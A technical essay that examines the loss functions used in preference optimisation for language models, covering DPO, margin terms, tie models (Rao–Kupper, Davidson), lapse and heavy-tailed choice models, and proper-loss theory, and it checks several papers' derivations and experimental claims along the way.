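The slope is zero when e^(2z) = 4, so the best gap is log 2 = 0.693. The sigmoid turns this gap into a probability of 2/3, so the policy implies that 67 per cent of people prefer A, when 80 per cent do.

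The difference comes from the records in which B wins. The proper loss on these records is ℓ₀(σ(z)) = z, but the training loss is ℓ₁(σ(−z)) = e^z. Training on winners minimises the proper loss only if these two losses are equal up to a constant. This holds when the loss is class-symmetric and the choice function satisfies F(−z) = 1 − F(z). For a given loss curve, the only choice function without abstention that meets both conditions is the one the calibration test gives.

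The mismatch affects the policy as well as the probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 0.1, an 80 per cent majority requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The exponential loss stops at a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Halving β would correct this error, because the exponential loss is calibrated to a steeper sigmoid. No value of β corrects the symmetric sigmoid loss, which pushes the gap towards infinity for any majority.

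The table gives the result for four combinations when the true share is 80 per cent. The theorem covers all of them.

| Loss curve | Assumed choice function | ℓ₁(q) | ℓ₀(q) | Stated after training on winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Sigmoid | −log q | −log(1 − q) | 80% |
| Exponential | Sigmoid | (1 − q)/q | log(q/(1 − q)) | 67% |
| Symmetric sigmoid | Sigmoid | 1 − q | −q − log(1 − q) | 100% |
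| Logistic | Probit | log(1 + e^(−Φ⁻¹(q))), with Φ the cumulative normal curve | No simple formula | 92% |

All four give a positive gap to the answer that the majority prefers, so in these cases a designer who only needs to know which of two answers is better can ignore the choice model. The choice model still matters if the policy should match the RLHF optimum under a particular choice model, because that optimum depends on the size of the gap.

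Zhou and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. No public review or reply appears to discuss the missing partner loss.

### Training with both partial losses

The missing half can go back into the objective. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a suitable format for the data: two answers in a given order, with a label of +1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. If the winner always came first, every label would be +1 and ℓ₀ would never apply. Including every record in both orders solves this. With the winner first, the exponential example charges ℓ₁(σ(z)) = e^(−z). With the loser first, it charges ℓ₀(σ(−z)) = −z. The loss per record is their sum:

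e^(−z) − z.

For the 80 per cent majority, the slope of the average loss is zero when

0.8 (e^(−z) + 1) = 0.2 (e^z + 1).

Dividing shows that e^z = 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8. The policy now states the true share.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, reached the same loss by another route. They let the policy estimate a ratio, the probability that the loser would win divided by the probability that the winner would win. Under Bradley–Terry the policy's estimate of this ratio is R = e^(−z). They measure the error in R with a Bregman divergence generated by a convex function h. The true ratio is unknown, but swapping the two answers in one term removes it from the objective and leaves

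h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

The last term comes from the swap, as −z does above. With h(R) = R log R − R, the loss is R + log R, which equals e^(−z) − z. Kim and colleagues prove that every strictly convex, twice-differentiable h gives the same optimal policy as DPO if the model can represent that policy. Their family, Bregman preference optimisation, therefore contains infinitely many losses that recover Bradley–Terry probabilities. *TokenRatio* (2026) applies the same method to individual tokens.

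Kim and colleagues also point out that a loss of the form f(σ(z)), which the earlier method f-PO uses as its simplified objective for pairs, can change the optimum, as training with ℓ₁ alone does. Their example is f(q) = (q − 1) log q. They treat e^(−f) as the probability of the recorded choice, although its values for the two possible choices do not add up to one. Their conclusion still holds, because setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows that the policy would imply a majority of about 69 per cent when the true majority is 80 per cent.

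In practice, recovering the right probabilities may matter less than how a loss distributes its gradient weight. The loss e^(−z) − z has weight e^(−z) + 1, which never drops below 1. At a gap of 5, its weight is still about 1.007, while DPO's has fallen to 0.007. Training on a pair that appears only once would drive the loss towards minus infinity.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless obtained the same win rate with this loss as with DPO, 48.5 per cent. They used each loss to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues, and GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the chosen answers in the data. The new loss gave slightly more varied answers on one measure of diversity and slightly less varied answers on two others. The best loss in the family gave a win rate of 57.0 per cent. All the win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 prompts.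 If so, the lead of 8.5 points is less than two standard errors, treating the two results as independent.

The best member has a gradient weight of

[e^(−(λ+1)z) + e^(λz)]/4,

where λ is an adjustable number. At λ = −1/2, it is the exponential loss applied to half the gap, which the calibration test also matches to the sigmoid. For positive λ, the weight grows at both ends, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin pull harder again. Bradley–Terry permits every value of λ, since the weights at −z and z always have the ratio e^z.

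The same repair works for any loss curve and any choice function without abstention. If w(z) is the gradient weight of the original curve, using both partial losses in both orders gives each record the weight

w(z) + [F(−z)/F(z)] w(−z).

For DPO, this doubles the weight. For the symmetric sigmoid loss with the sigmoid choice function, the total weight is σ(−z) and the two partial losses add up to −log σ(z). Repairing this loss, which cannot recover any choice probability, therefore produces DPO's loss.

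The theorem shows that every decreasing loss curve, convex or not, can be made compatible with any choice function, and its proof supplies the term a designer must add to do this. But the designer has to know F to calculate that term, so the method still depends on the choice model, through the added term instead of the loss curve.

Abstention makes the partner harder to use. If people can decline to choose, the alternative to "chose A" is "chose B or abstained", and ℓ₀ applies to both. Suppose that 60 per cent choose A, 15 per cent choose B and 25 per cent abstain. The proper loss recovers 0.6 as the probability of choosing A only if the data include the abstentions. Ordinary preference records omit them, so A wins 80 per cent of the recorded choices, and the same records could come from people who never abstain. A designer who wants to use the full range of choice functions in the theorem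 would therefore have to record abstentions.

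## Where margin terms come from

Several successors to DPO subtract a positive number γ from the reward gap before applying the loss:

g(z) = −log σ(z − γ).

SimPO is the best-known example, and combines one fixed γ for all pairs with its length-normalised reward. The margin shifts DPO's loss curve to the right and changes the gradient weight from σ(−z) to σ(γ − z). With γ = 1, a pair at the start of training has a weight of 0.731 instead of 0.5, and a pair with a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.269 instead of 0.119. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for longer on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

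Papers often call γ a "target margin", but the logistic curve has no target. A pair that appears only once still has its best gap at infinity. The margin matters more for pairs on which people disagree. By the calibration test, if a share p of people prefer an answer, the best gap z satisfies

p/(1 − p) = σ(γ + z)/σ(γ − z).

A margin of 1 makes the best gap about 1.86 times as large as DPO's when the majority is slim, and about 1 larger than DPO's when it is overwhelming. With the exponential loss, a margin only multiplies the loss by e^γ, so the best gap does not change.

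### Winning by a given amount

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, wanted to use information that ordinary preference records leave out, namely how much better the chosen answer is. Their method, ODPO, gives each pair its own margin, which they call an offset:

γ = α f(s_w − s_l).

Here s_w and s_l are scores for the two answers, f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength.

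The derivation uses the random-utility account of Bradley–Terry, in which perceived reward includes a Gumbel error. The difference between two of these errors follows the logistic distribution with scale 1. Amini and colleagues give its variance as 1, but it is π²/3, about 3.29. The chosen answer therefore seems better by more than γ with probability σ(z − γ), and ODPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

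A margin term γ treats a record as evidence that the chosen answer seemed better by at least γ. A score difference is more specific. If it means that a person perceived a difference of exactly d, the same random-utility model gives the record a likelihood of σ(z − d) σ(d − z), which is highest when the gap z equals d. ODPO's loss, however, keeps falling as z grows beyond d.

The offset has a simpler meaning when f is a straight line through zero, so that the offset changes sign when the other answer wins. The loss is then plain DPO with a new reference policy, proportional to π_ref · e^(αs/β), which is the policy RLHF would produce with αs as the reward. ODPO then amounts to tuning the model on the scores first and on the preferences afterwards. If α is 1, answer A scores one point more than B, and 70 per cent of people choose A, the best gap is log(0.7/0.3) + 1 ≈ 1.85.

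Amini and colleagues tested ODPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying both the preferences and the scores. They looked for the runs that no other run beat on both average reward and KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all of these runs when the data contained 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66 per cent of them with 7,500 pairs. In a second task, avoiding toxic text, its share of such runs was 100 per cent with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent with 10,000. On summarisation, where people provided the scores, ODPO also beat human-written summaries more often than DPO did. But ODPO used the scores and DPO did not, so the comparisons measure the combined value of that extra information and a margin.

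### A constant in one partial loss

Zhou and colleagues derive the margin from a forecaster's losses. They add a constant c to ℓ₁, the partial loss for one outcome, and leave ℓ₀ unchanged. If that outcome has probability p, the expected loss rises by pc whatever the forecaster states. Forecasting p therefore still minimises the expected loss, so the loss is still proper.

The canonical choice function does change, because it is the inverse of ℓ₀ − ℓ₁, which has fallen by c. For the log loss, σ(z) becomes σ(z + c). Zhou and colleagues evaluate this function at −z, the loser's reward minus the winner's, where it gives the probability that a person does not choose the recorded winner. The probability that the person does choose it is

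1 − σ(c − z) = σ(z − c),

and its negative logarithm is the margin loss with γ = c. Multiplying both partial losses by a as well gives γ = c/a.

Zhou and colleagues require this γ to be at least zero, so that the probabilities of the two choices never sum to more than one. With γ = 1 and two equally good answers, each has a probability of 0.269, and the remaining 46 per cent of people abstain. The sign is easy to get wrong because one of their corollaries takes the canonical function itself as the choice function. If that function were σ(z + 1), the two probabilities would sum to 1.46 for equally good answers, and only a negative c would be admissible.

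The lemma shows that a margin is compatible with a proper loss, but it doesn't explain why people would abstain, and Zhou and colleagues' axioms rule abstention out, as calculated earlier. They also trace SimPO's margin to the "home advantage" in sports statistics, which is a different kind of term. A home advantage belongs to a team that is known before the match. If it is 1 and the teams are otherwise equal, the home side has a 73 per cent chance of winning and the visitors have 27 per cent. SimPO's margin counts against whichever answer wins, so with a margin of 1, two equal answers each have a 27 per cent chance of winning. The closest counterpart of a home advantage in preference data would be a habit of choosing the answer shown first.

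### Judges who miss small differences

Rao and Kupper gave a reason for abstention in 1967. They argued that some judges cannot perceive small differences and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If the perceived difference is the reward gap plus a logistic error, and γ is the threshold, then

- the judge chooses A with probability σ(z − γ),
- the judge chooses B with probability σ(−z − γ),
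- the judge declares a tie with probability (e^(2γ) − 1) σ(z − γ) σ(−z − γ).

Chen and colleagues built the method DPO-RK on this model. For a pair with a winner, the loss is −log σ(z − γ), the same as ODPO's with a fixed offset. For a tie, the loss is the negative logarithm of the tie probability. Its slope is σ(γ + z) − σ(γ − z), so training on ties moves the gap towards zero from either side. Because of the margin, training on decided pairs pushes the answers apart more strongly than in DPO. If a developer discards the ties and keeps the margin, nothing in the loss counteracts that stronger push.

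An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who choose between two answers choose A. Plain DPO fits a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Now suppose that the judges follow Rao and Kupper's model with γ = 1, and that somebody has removed the ties. The true gap must satisfy

σ(z − 1)/σ(−z − 1) = 0.7/0.3,

which gives z = 0.58. At this gap about 40 per cent of all judges choose A, 17 per cent choose B and 43 per cent declare a tie. DPO overestimates the gap because it mistakes the remaining 57 per cent for everybody.

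One might expect a margin of 1 to correct the error, since 1 is the judges' true threshold. Instead, the margin loss on the decided records has its minimum where

0.7 σ(1 − z) = 0.3 σ(1 + z),

and the solution is z = 1.43. The correction goes in the wrong direction. With ties removed, the margin that recovers 0.58 is −1, which Zhou and colleagues' condition excludes. Once the tied pairs are back in the data with their own term, the loss with γ = 1 has its minimum at 0.58. A margin loss is therefore the likelihood of the tie model only if the ties stay in the data.

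### Davidson's alternative

Rao and Kupper's model violates Luce's choice axiom, because the odds between the two answers among decided pairs are no longer the ratio of their strengths. In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed a model that keeps this ratio. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The probability of choosing A is then

1/(1 + e^(−z) + 2ν e^(−z/2)),

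where ν controls how common ties are. The odds of A against B are e^z for any ν, so dropping the ties leaves exactly the Bradley–Terry model. For a developer who discards ties, Davidson's model leads back to plain DPO with no margin at all.

Chen and colleagues' second method, DPO-D, uses this model with ν = 1, which simplifies the formula to σ(z/2)². The model then behaves as though each judge compared the answers twice, with half the reward gap each time, and declared a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. The loss for a decided pair is 2 log(1 + e^(−z/2)). Without the tie term, this loss also fits too large a reward gap, twice that of DPO.

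The table gives the results for the 70 per cent majority. The last column shows the policy's required ratio of the two answers' probabilities divided by the reference policy's ratio, with β = 0.1.

| Loss | Records | Best gap | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, γ = 1, with tie term | Decided and tied | 0.58 | 340 |
| Rao–Kupper, γ = 1, likelihood given that the judge chose | Decided | 0.58 | 340 |
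| Plain DPO | Decided | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| Margin loss, γ = 1 | Decided | 1.43 | 1.6 million |
| DPO-D's loss for decided pairs, ν = 1 | Decided | 1.69 | 23 million |

It is hard to tell which tie model is right from decided comparisons alone. If three answers are ranked and each beats the next in 70 per cent of decided comparisons, Davidson's model predicts that the first beats the third in 84.5 per cent, and Rao and Kupper's, with γ = 1, predicts 84.1. Separating these predictions by two standard errors would take about 30,000 judgements of that pair. A count of the ties would tell us much more about the threshold, but data sets for DPO seldom include one. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality.

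### Experiments with ties

Chen and colleagues tested whether ties are worth keeping. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts they had no such scores, so they first trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

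Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly better answer as the winner, lowered performance at nearly every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. With the same tied pairs added, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference policy.

Training with ties also changed the gaps on new translation pairs. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward gap at β = 0.1, and how often Rao and Kupper's model correctly classified a pair as clear or tied from its gap.

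| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, all pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

A model trained only on pairs with a clear winner had strong preferences, in either direction, between translations of nearly equal quality. DPO-RK mostly removed these preferences. The ties came from automatic scores rather than from judges who declined to choose, so the experiments test whether the tie term is useful, not the theory of perception behind it. In the main comparisons, DPO-RK was always trained with tied pairs, so they do not show the effect of its margin alone.

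### SimPO's margin

SimPO has the margin but no tie term, so the tie model does not justify it. Its support is mainly empirical. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned models with SimPO and DPO. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
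|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 54.3 | 32.7 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 29.3 | 17.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8 | 70.9 | 60.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 59.0 |

SimPO did better than DPO on all four models on the first benchmark and on two of the four on the second. However, SimPO averages over tokens, omits the reference policy and adds a margin, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these changes helped.

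Two of these changes are related, because DPO's reference policy already acts as a margin. DPO's loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

so the second term plays the part of γ, with a different value for each pair. Apart from the length correction, SimPO replaces this term with a constant. The two kinds of margin affect disputed pairs differently. DPO's term changes sign when the other answer wins, so it moves the starting point and leaves the fitted choice probabilities alone. SimPO's constant never changes sign, and it distorts them in the way the 70 per cent example shows.

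### When the reference policy's margin is negative

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build an objection to DPO on this second reading of its loss. They prove that, as β grows, DPO's loss divided by β approaches

max(0, δ_ref − δ),

where δ is the policy's log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] and δ_ref is the same quantity for the reference. This is a ranking loss with δ_ref as its target. If the reference considers the rejected answer more likely, the target is negative, and a policy can reach it while still favouring the rejected answer.

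Such pairs are probably common. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most leading preference-trained models give the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs from widely used data sets.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the best RLHF policy gives every preferred answer the higher probability. An example shows that this condition is unnecessary. Let β be 0.1, let 80 per cent of people prefer A, and let the reference make B e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as A. Under Bradley–Terry the true reward gap is log 4 = 1.39. RLHF raises δ, the log-odds of A over B, from −20 by 1.39/0.1, to −6.1, so its best policy still makes B about 460 times as likely as A. DPO's loss is lowest when its implied reward gap is also 1.39, which gives the same policy. Both methods leave B ahead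 because the KL penalty keeps them near a bad reference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can produce such a policy and call it the best trade-off.

They also argue that DPO's gradient is too weak to escape from this region. But the gradient's weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, however bad the reference is. In the example, it falls to 0.119 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Progress is slow, but no slower than for any other pair that needs a gap of 2.

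Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a constant κ times the average of δ over the recorded pairs. The slope of log π is 1/π, so the optimality conditions now make the true reward gap equal to

z − κ [1/π(y_w|x) + 1/π(y_l|x)].

To keep the margin fixed during training, they replace π in the brackets with π_ref. The margin comes from the training objective, and the model of human choice is still Bradley–Terry. But the formula can't be used literally for whole answers. If every token has probability 0.5, 1/π_ref is about 10¹⁵ for a 50-token answer and 10³⁰ for a 100-token answer, so no single κ gives a moderate margin for both.

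In their experiment with Llama-3-8B, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9 for SimPO and 25.1 for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6, SimPO 30.0 and DPO 28.9, and the 90 per cent intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. Sun and colleagues reported 54.3 per cent for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the same base model. Results differ far more between the two laboratories' set-ups than between the methods, so we cannot rank the methods by comparing figures from separate papers.

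### The consistency argument

Mohri and Zhong (2026) make a stronger claim in *Mind the Gap*, that a loss needs a margin to guarantee correct rankings. They call a loss consistent if a model that gets close to the lowest achievable loss also gets close to the fewest achievable misranked pairs. They prove that ordinary losses, including DPO's, give no useful guarantee of such consistency for models such as neural networks.

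The proof uses two answers so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a small amount ε. Suppose everybody prefers the second answer. A model that scores both equally is then always wrong, because by convention a tie counts as preferring the first answer. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, its logistic loss is 0.693, and no model in the class can get below 0.688. A model can therefore have a ranking error of 100 per cent even when its loss is within 0.005 of the best in the class.

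Mohri and Zhong then prove a bound for losses with a margin γ. The excess ranking error is at most the excess margin loss divided by Φ(−γ), where Φ is the loss curve, plus a term for how far the models fall short of the margin. In the example above, with γ = 1, this term is 1.306/1.313 = 0.994. The whole bound is 1, so it still permits an error of 100 per cent.

The proof of the bound also works at γ = 0, so a loss without a margin has a guarantee of the same form. For the logistic loss, that guarantee can be tighter. If a model ranks every pair correctly with a gap of 2, the bound on its error is Φ(2)/Φ(0) = 18 per cent without a margin and Φ(1)/Φ(−1) = 24 per cent with a margin of 1. Mohri and Zhong also prove that plain DPO is consistent when the data contain finitely many pairs with no disagreement and the model can scale up its scores. They therefore do not show that a margin is necessary.

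They use the ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ) to compare losses for a model whose gaps cannot exceed K. At a given margin γ, the ratio is smaller for losses that rise steeply on misranked pairs, such as the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − z)³. They criticise bounded losses, which flatten out on badly misranked pairs, because their ratio approaches 1 as the margin grows. But the cubic hinge's ratio also approaches 1. With K = 1, it is 0.30 at γ = 2, 0.75 at γ = 10 and 0.97 at γ = 100.

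### Margins that differ between pairs

Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to a distance between the two answers, such as the difference between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They do not recommend one margin for all pairs, because it would force near-synonyms apart. A margin that grows with distance would be an odd model of ties, because judges would have no threshold for near-synonyms and a high one for unrelated answers. The loss would also still lack a term for ties.

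Llama-3-8B was trained five times with each method on UltraFeedback, a data set of preferences labelled by AI, and tested on how often it ranked new pairs of answers correctly. When the answers were dissimilar, accuracy was 79.0 per cent with SA-DPO, 78.0 with SimPO and 76.6 with DPO. On the 20 per cent of pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart, it was 70.0, 65.0 and 59.0 per cent respectively.

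A further test used 100 pairs of nearly identical answers. DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and SA-DPO with 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong attribute to SA-DPO's relaxed margin. But some other difference in the training must explain the result, because plain DPO has no margin to relax and SA-DPO's loss is at least as high as DPO's at any given gap. The final gaps were about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the synonyms much more than DPO did, although it is meant to leave them together.

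In γ-PO, Sun and colleagues make the margin depend on the policy's current reward gap. They regard pairs with small gaps as ambiguous and possibly mislabelled, so γ-PO lowers the margin for those pairs and raises it for pairs with large gaps. At each training step, it chooses the margins that minimise the loss plus a penalty for unequal margins. The loss is most sensitive to the margin when the gap is small, so the margins for those pairs fall the most.

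They liken this to label smoothing, which treats every label as wrong with a small probability ε. Their formula for ε has the wrong sign, because it equates the values of the two losses instead of their gradients. If a pair has a gap of 0.5 and its margin falls from 1 to 0.9, the formula gives an ε of −8.6 per cent. Matching the gradients gives 1.6 per cent, which supports their interpretation.

Replacing SimPO's fixed margin with γ-PO's tests only the choice of margin. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 points for Llama, 1.9 for Mistral, 1.1 for Gemma and 5.7 for Qwen. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gains on Arena-Hard, in the same order, were 5.8, 2.2, 6.7 and 5.8 points. After Sun and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels in Mistral's training data, the average over the benchmarks was 24.7 with γ-PO and 23.1 with the fixed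 margin.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, adjust the margin in the opposite direction, strengthening the gradient on pairs that the policy misranks and weakening it on pairs that it ranks correctly. They too report better results than earlier methods. The designs differ because Sun and colleagues suspect that a misranked pair has the wrong label, whereas Deng and colleagues suspect that the policy is wrong.

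A margin that depends on the gap also changes the shape of the loss curve. If training treats the current margin γ(z) as a constant when it computes the gradient, a pair's weight is σ(γ(z) − z). If the margin rises from 0.5 at a gap of −1 to 1.5 at a gap of 1, the weights at those gaps are 0.818 and 0.622, compared with 0.881 and 0.5 for a fixed margin of 1. Wherever the margin rises faster than the gap, the weight increases with the gap and the loss curve is no longer convex.

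## How non-convex losses arise and what they do to training

Letting the margin vary with the gap is an indirect way to make the loss non-convex. Ordinary maximum likelihood also gives a non-convex loss if the choice model assumes that people sometimes answer at random.

### Random answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this assumption six years before DPO. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices. They used the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero however much better one clip is.

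Under this assumption, the person follows Bradley–Terry nine times in ten and otherwise tosses a coin:

F(z) = 0.9 σ(z) + 0.05.

Psychologists call such random answers lapses. The probabilities of the two choices still add up to one, so −log(0.9 σ(z) + 0.05) passes the likelihood test without abstention. However badly the policy misranks a pair, the recorded choice keeps a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss never exceeds −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00. This limit makes the loss non-convex, because a decreasing convex loss never gets flatter as the gap z falls and so would rise without bound. The lapse loss is convex for gaps above −1.47 and concave below.

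Lapses also change the best gap for disputed pairs. If 90 per cent of people choose an answer, the best gap is 2.83 instead of DPO's 2.20, because in this model lapses account for half of the dissent. For majorities of 95 per cent or more, the best gap is infinite.

Some later accounts of the method omit the lapse term. For example, *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, presents Christiano and colleagues' framework with the plain Bradley–Terry formula.

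The same formula describes a data set in which 5 per cent of the labels are the wrong way round, since 0.95 σ(z) + 0.05 σ(−z) = 0.9 σ(z) + 0.05. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives this likelihood for a general error rate and then replaces its negative logarithm with an upper bound, known as conservative DPO:

−0.95 log σ(z) − 0.05 log σ(−z).

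The bound is convex and has no upper limit. At a gap of −6 its loss is 5.70, compared with 2.95 for the exact likelihood. Two losses for the same error model can therefore penalise badly misranked pairs very differently.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Non-convex losses can also arise when everyone pays attention. In a random-utility model, the choice function F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors. The negative log-likelihood, −log F(z), is convex exactly when log F is concave. This holds if the errors are independent and have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), because their difference then has a log-concave density too, which makes F log-concave. Gumbel and normal errors both have log-concave densities, so they give convex losses.

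Cauchy errors are not, because very large errors are too common. If the difference between the errors follows the standard Cauchy distribution, the choice function is

F(z) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π.

When the gap z is very negative, F(z) is close to 1/(π|z|), so the loss grows like log |z|. The loss has no upper limit, but it eventually grows more slowly than any rising straight line, so it cannot be convex.

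The gradient weight of a negative log-likelihood is F′(z)/F(z), the relative rate at which the probability of the recorded choice rises as the gap grows. If training raises the gap of a badly misranked pair from −6 to −5, the recorded choice becomes 2.7 times as probable under Bradley–Terry. It becomes only 20 per cent more probable under the Cauchy model and 7 per cent more probable under the model with lapses, because both already assign surprising choices a higher probability than Bradley–Terry does. The table gives the weights for four models.

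| Model | z = −10 | z = −6 | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit (normal errors) | 10.1 | 6.16 | 4.23 | 2.37 | 0.798 | 0.055 |
| Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Cauchy | 0.099 | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.431 | 0.637 | 0.075 |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% lapses | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.112 |

Lapses hardly change the weight for correctly ranked pairs, but at a gap of −6 they reduce it from 0.998 to 0.043. By contrast, normally distributed errors make large mistakes so improbable that the weight keeps growing as the ranking gets worse.

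### Outliers and hard pairs

DPO starts with every gap at zero, where lapses make little difference. The loss curves start to matter when training on other records drives a pair's gap far below zero. That pair's record may be a mistake, which training should ignore, or it may be correct but hard to fit.

Suppose a dataset compares five answers, a to e, in five records: a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a. DPO's loss has a single minimum of 3.47, where all five answers have equal rewards. Equal rewards also give 3.47 under the lapse loss, but a policy can lower that total to 3.20 by ranking the answers from a to e with large gaps between their rewards. The first four records then contribute 0.05 each, and the last, which contradicts the ranking, contributes 3.00. Four other rankings give the same total, each contradicting a different one of the first four records.

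Gradient descent would not find any of the five rankings from DPO's usual starting point, where all rewards are equal, because equal rewards are still a local minimum of the lapse loss. A run that starts close to one of the rankings moves further towards it. The result depends on the starting point, which cannot happen with a convex loss curve when the policy can set each reward freely.

Now suppose that the data contain each of the first four records twice and "e beats a" only once. Under DPO, the contradicting record still holds the gap between neighbouring answers to 0.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.59, although every record of those pairs agrees. The lapse loss no longer has a local minimum at zero, and training from there widens the gaps without limit, which in effect discards the contradicting record. This is the right result if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but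 not if the annotator was the only one to notice a dangerous error in answer a, because that record is then the most useful in the set.

Pairs can be hard to recover even when a loss discards them unintentionally. If plain gradient descent with small steps acts on the gap of a single pair, the lapse loss takes 4.3 times as many steps as DPO's loss to bring the gap from −6 to 0, and 112 times as many to bring it from −10 to 0. In a run of ordinary length, such a pair would stay misranked unless training on other pairs happened to correct it.

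When training a language model, even DPO's loss isn't guaranteed to have a single minimum, so the main problem a bounded loss adds is its flat region, where gradients are close to zero.

### Proper losses and convexity

Savage's theory of proper losses requires only that the expected loss of an honest forecaster, L(q), be concave in the probability q. It places no condition on the shape of the loss as a function of the gap. The loss is convex in the gap when a designer uses the canonical choice function, as DPO does. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless call it a surprise that their theorem does not require convexity, because Savage's theory had so far supported convex losses.

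Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008), in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, had already argued that machine learning researchers chose losses in the wrong order. Starting with a loss curve fixes both L and the choice function, whereas a designer who starts with L can still pick the choice function. They combined the square loss's L(q) = q(1 − q) with a sigmoid choice function, which gives the Savage loss.

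They wanted the loss to be robust to outliers. They built it into a boosting algorithm, SavageBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, and tested it on ten small data sets with varying amounts of contamination. SavageBoost generally had lower error than AdaBoost and RealBoost at every level of contamination, and they report that it was also less sensitive to outliers than LogitBoost, the most robust of the older methods. It also needed fewer rounds of training. The results support the argument about outliers, but we can learn little from them about fine-tuning a language model because the tests were small classification problems.

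Masnadi-Shirazi et al. (2010) argued in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision* that a robust loss should also penalise examples classified correctly by too wide a margin. Their Tangent loss therefore rises again for large positive gaps, as IPO's parabola does, so Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not cover it.

Reid and Williamson worked out exactly when a proper loss gives a convex curve. Let c(q) = −L″(q) be the curvature of the honest forecaster's loss, and let s(q) be the slope of the inverse of the choice function. The curves for both outcomes are convex if and only if

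−1/q ≤ c′(q)/c(q) − s′(q)/s(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q)

for every q between 0 and 1. In a canonical connection s equals c, so the middle term is zero and the condition always holds. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024), which restates the theorem, traces this pairing to work on "matching losses" in the 1990s.

For the Savage loss, c is constant and s(q) = 1/[q(1 − q)], so the middle term is 1/q − 1/(1 − q). This exceeds the upper limit when q is below 1/3. On the sigmoid, a probability of 1/3 corresponds to a gap of −0.69, where the Savage loss has its largest gradient weight. For the log loss, the condition reduces to log F and log(1 − F) both being concave, which fails for Cauchy errors and lapses. A designer can therefore get a non-convex loss by changing the measure of fit while keeping Bradley–Terry, or by changing the choice function while keeping the log loss.

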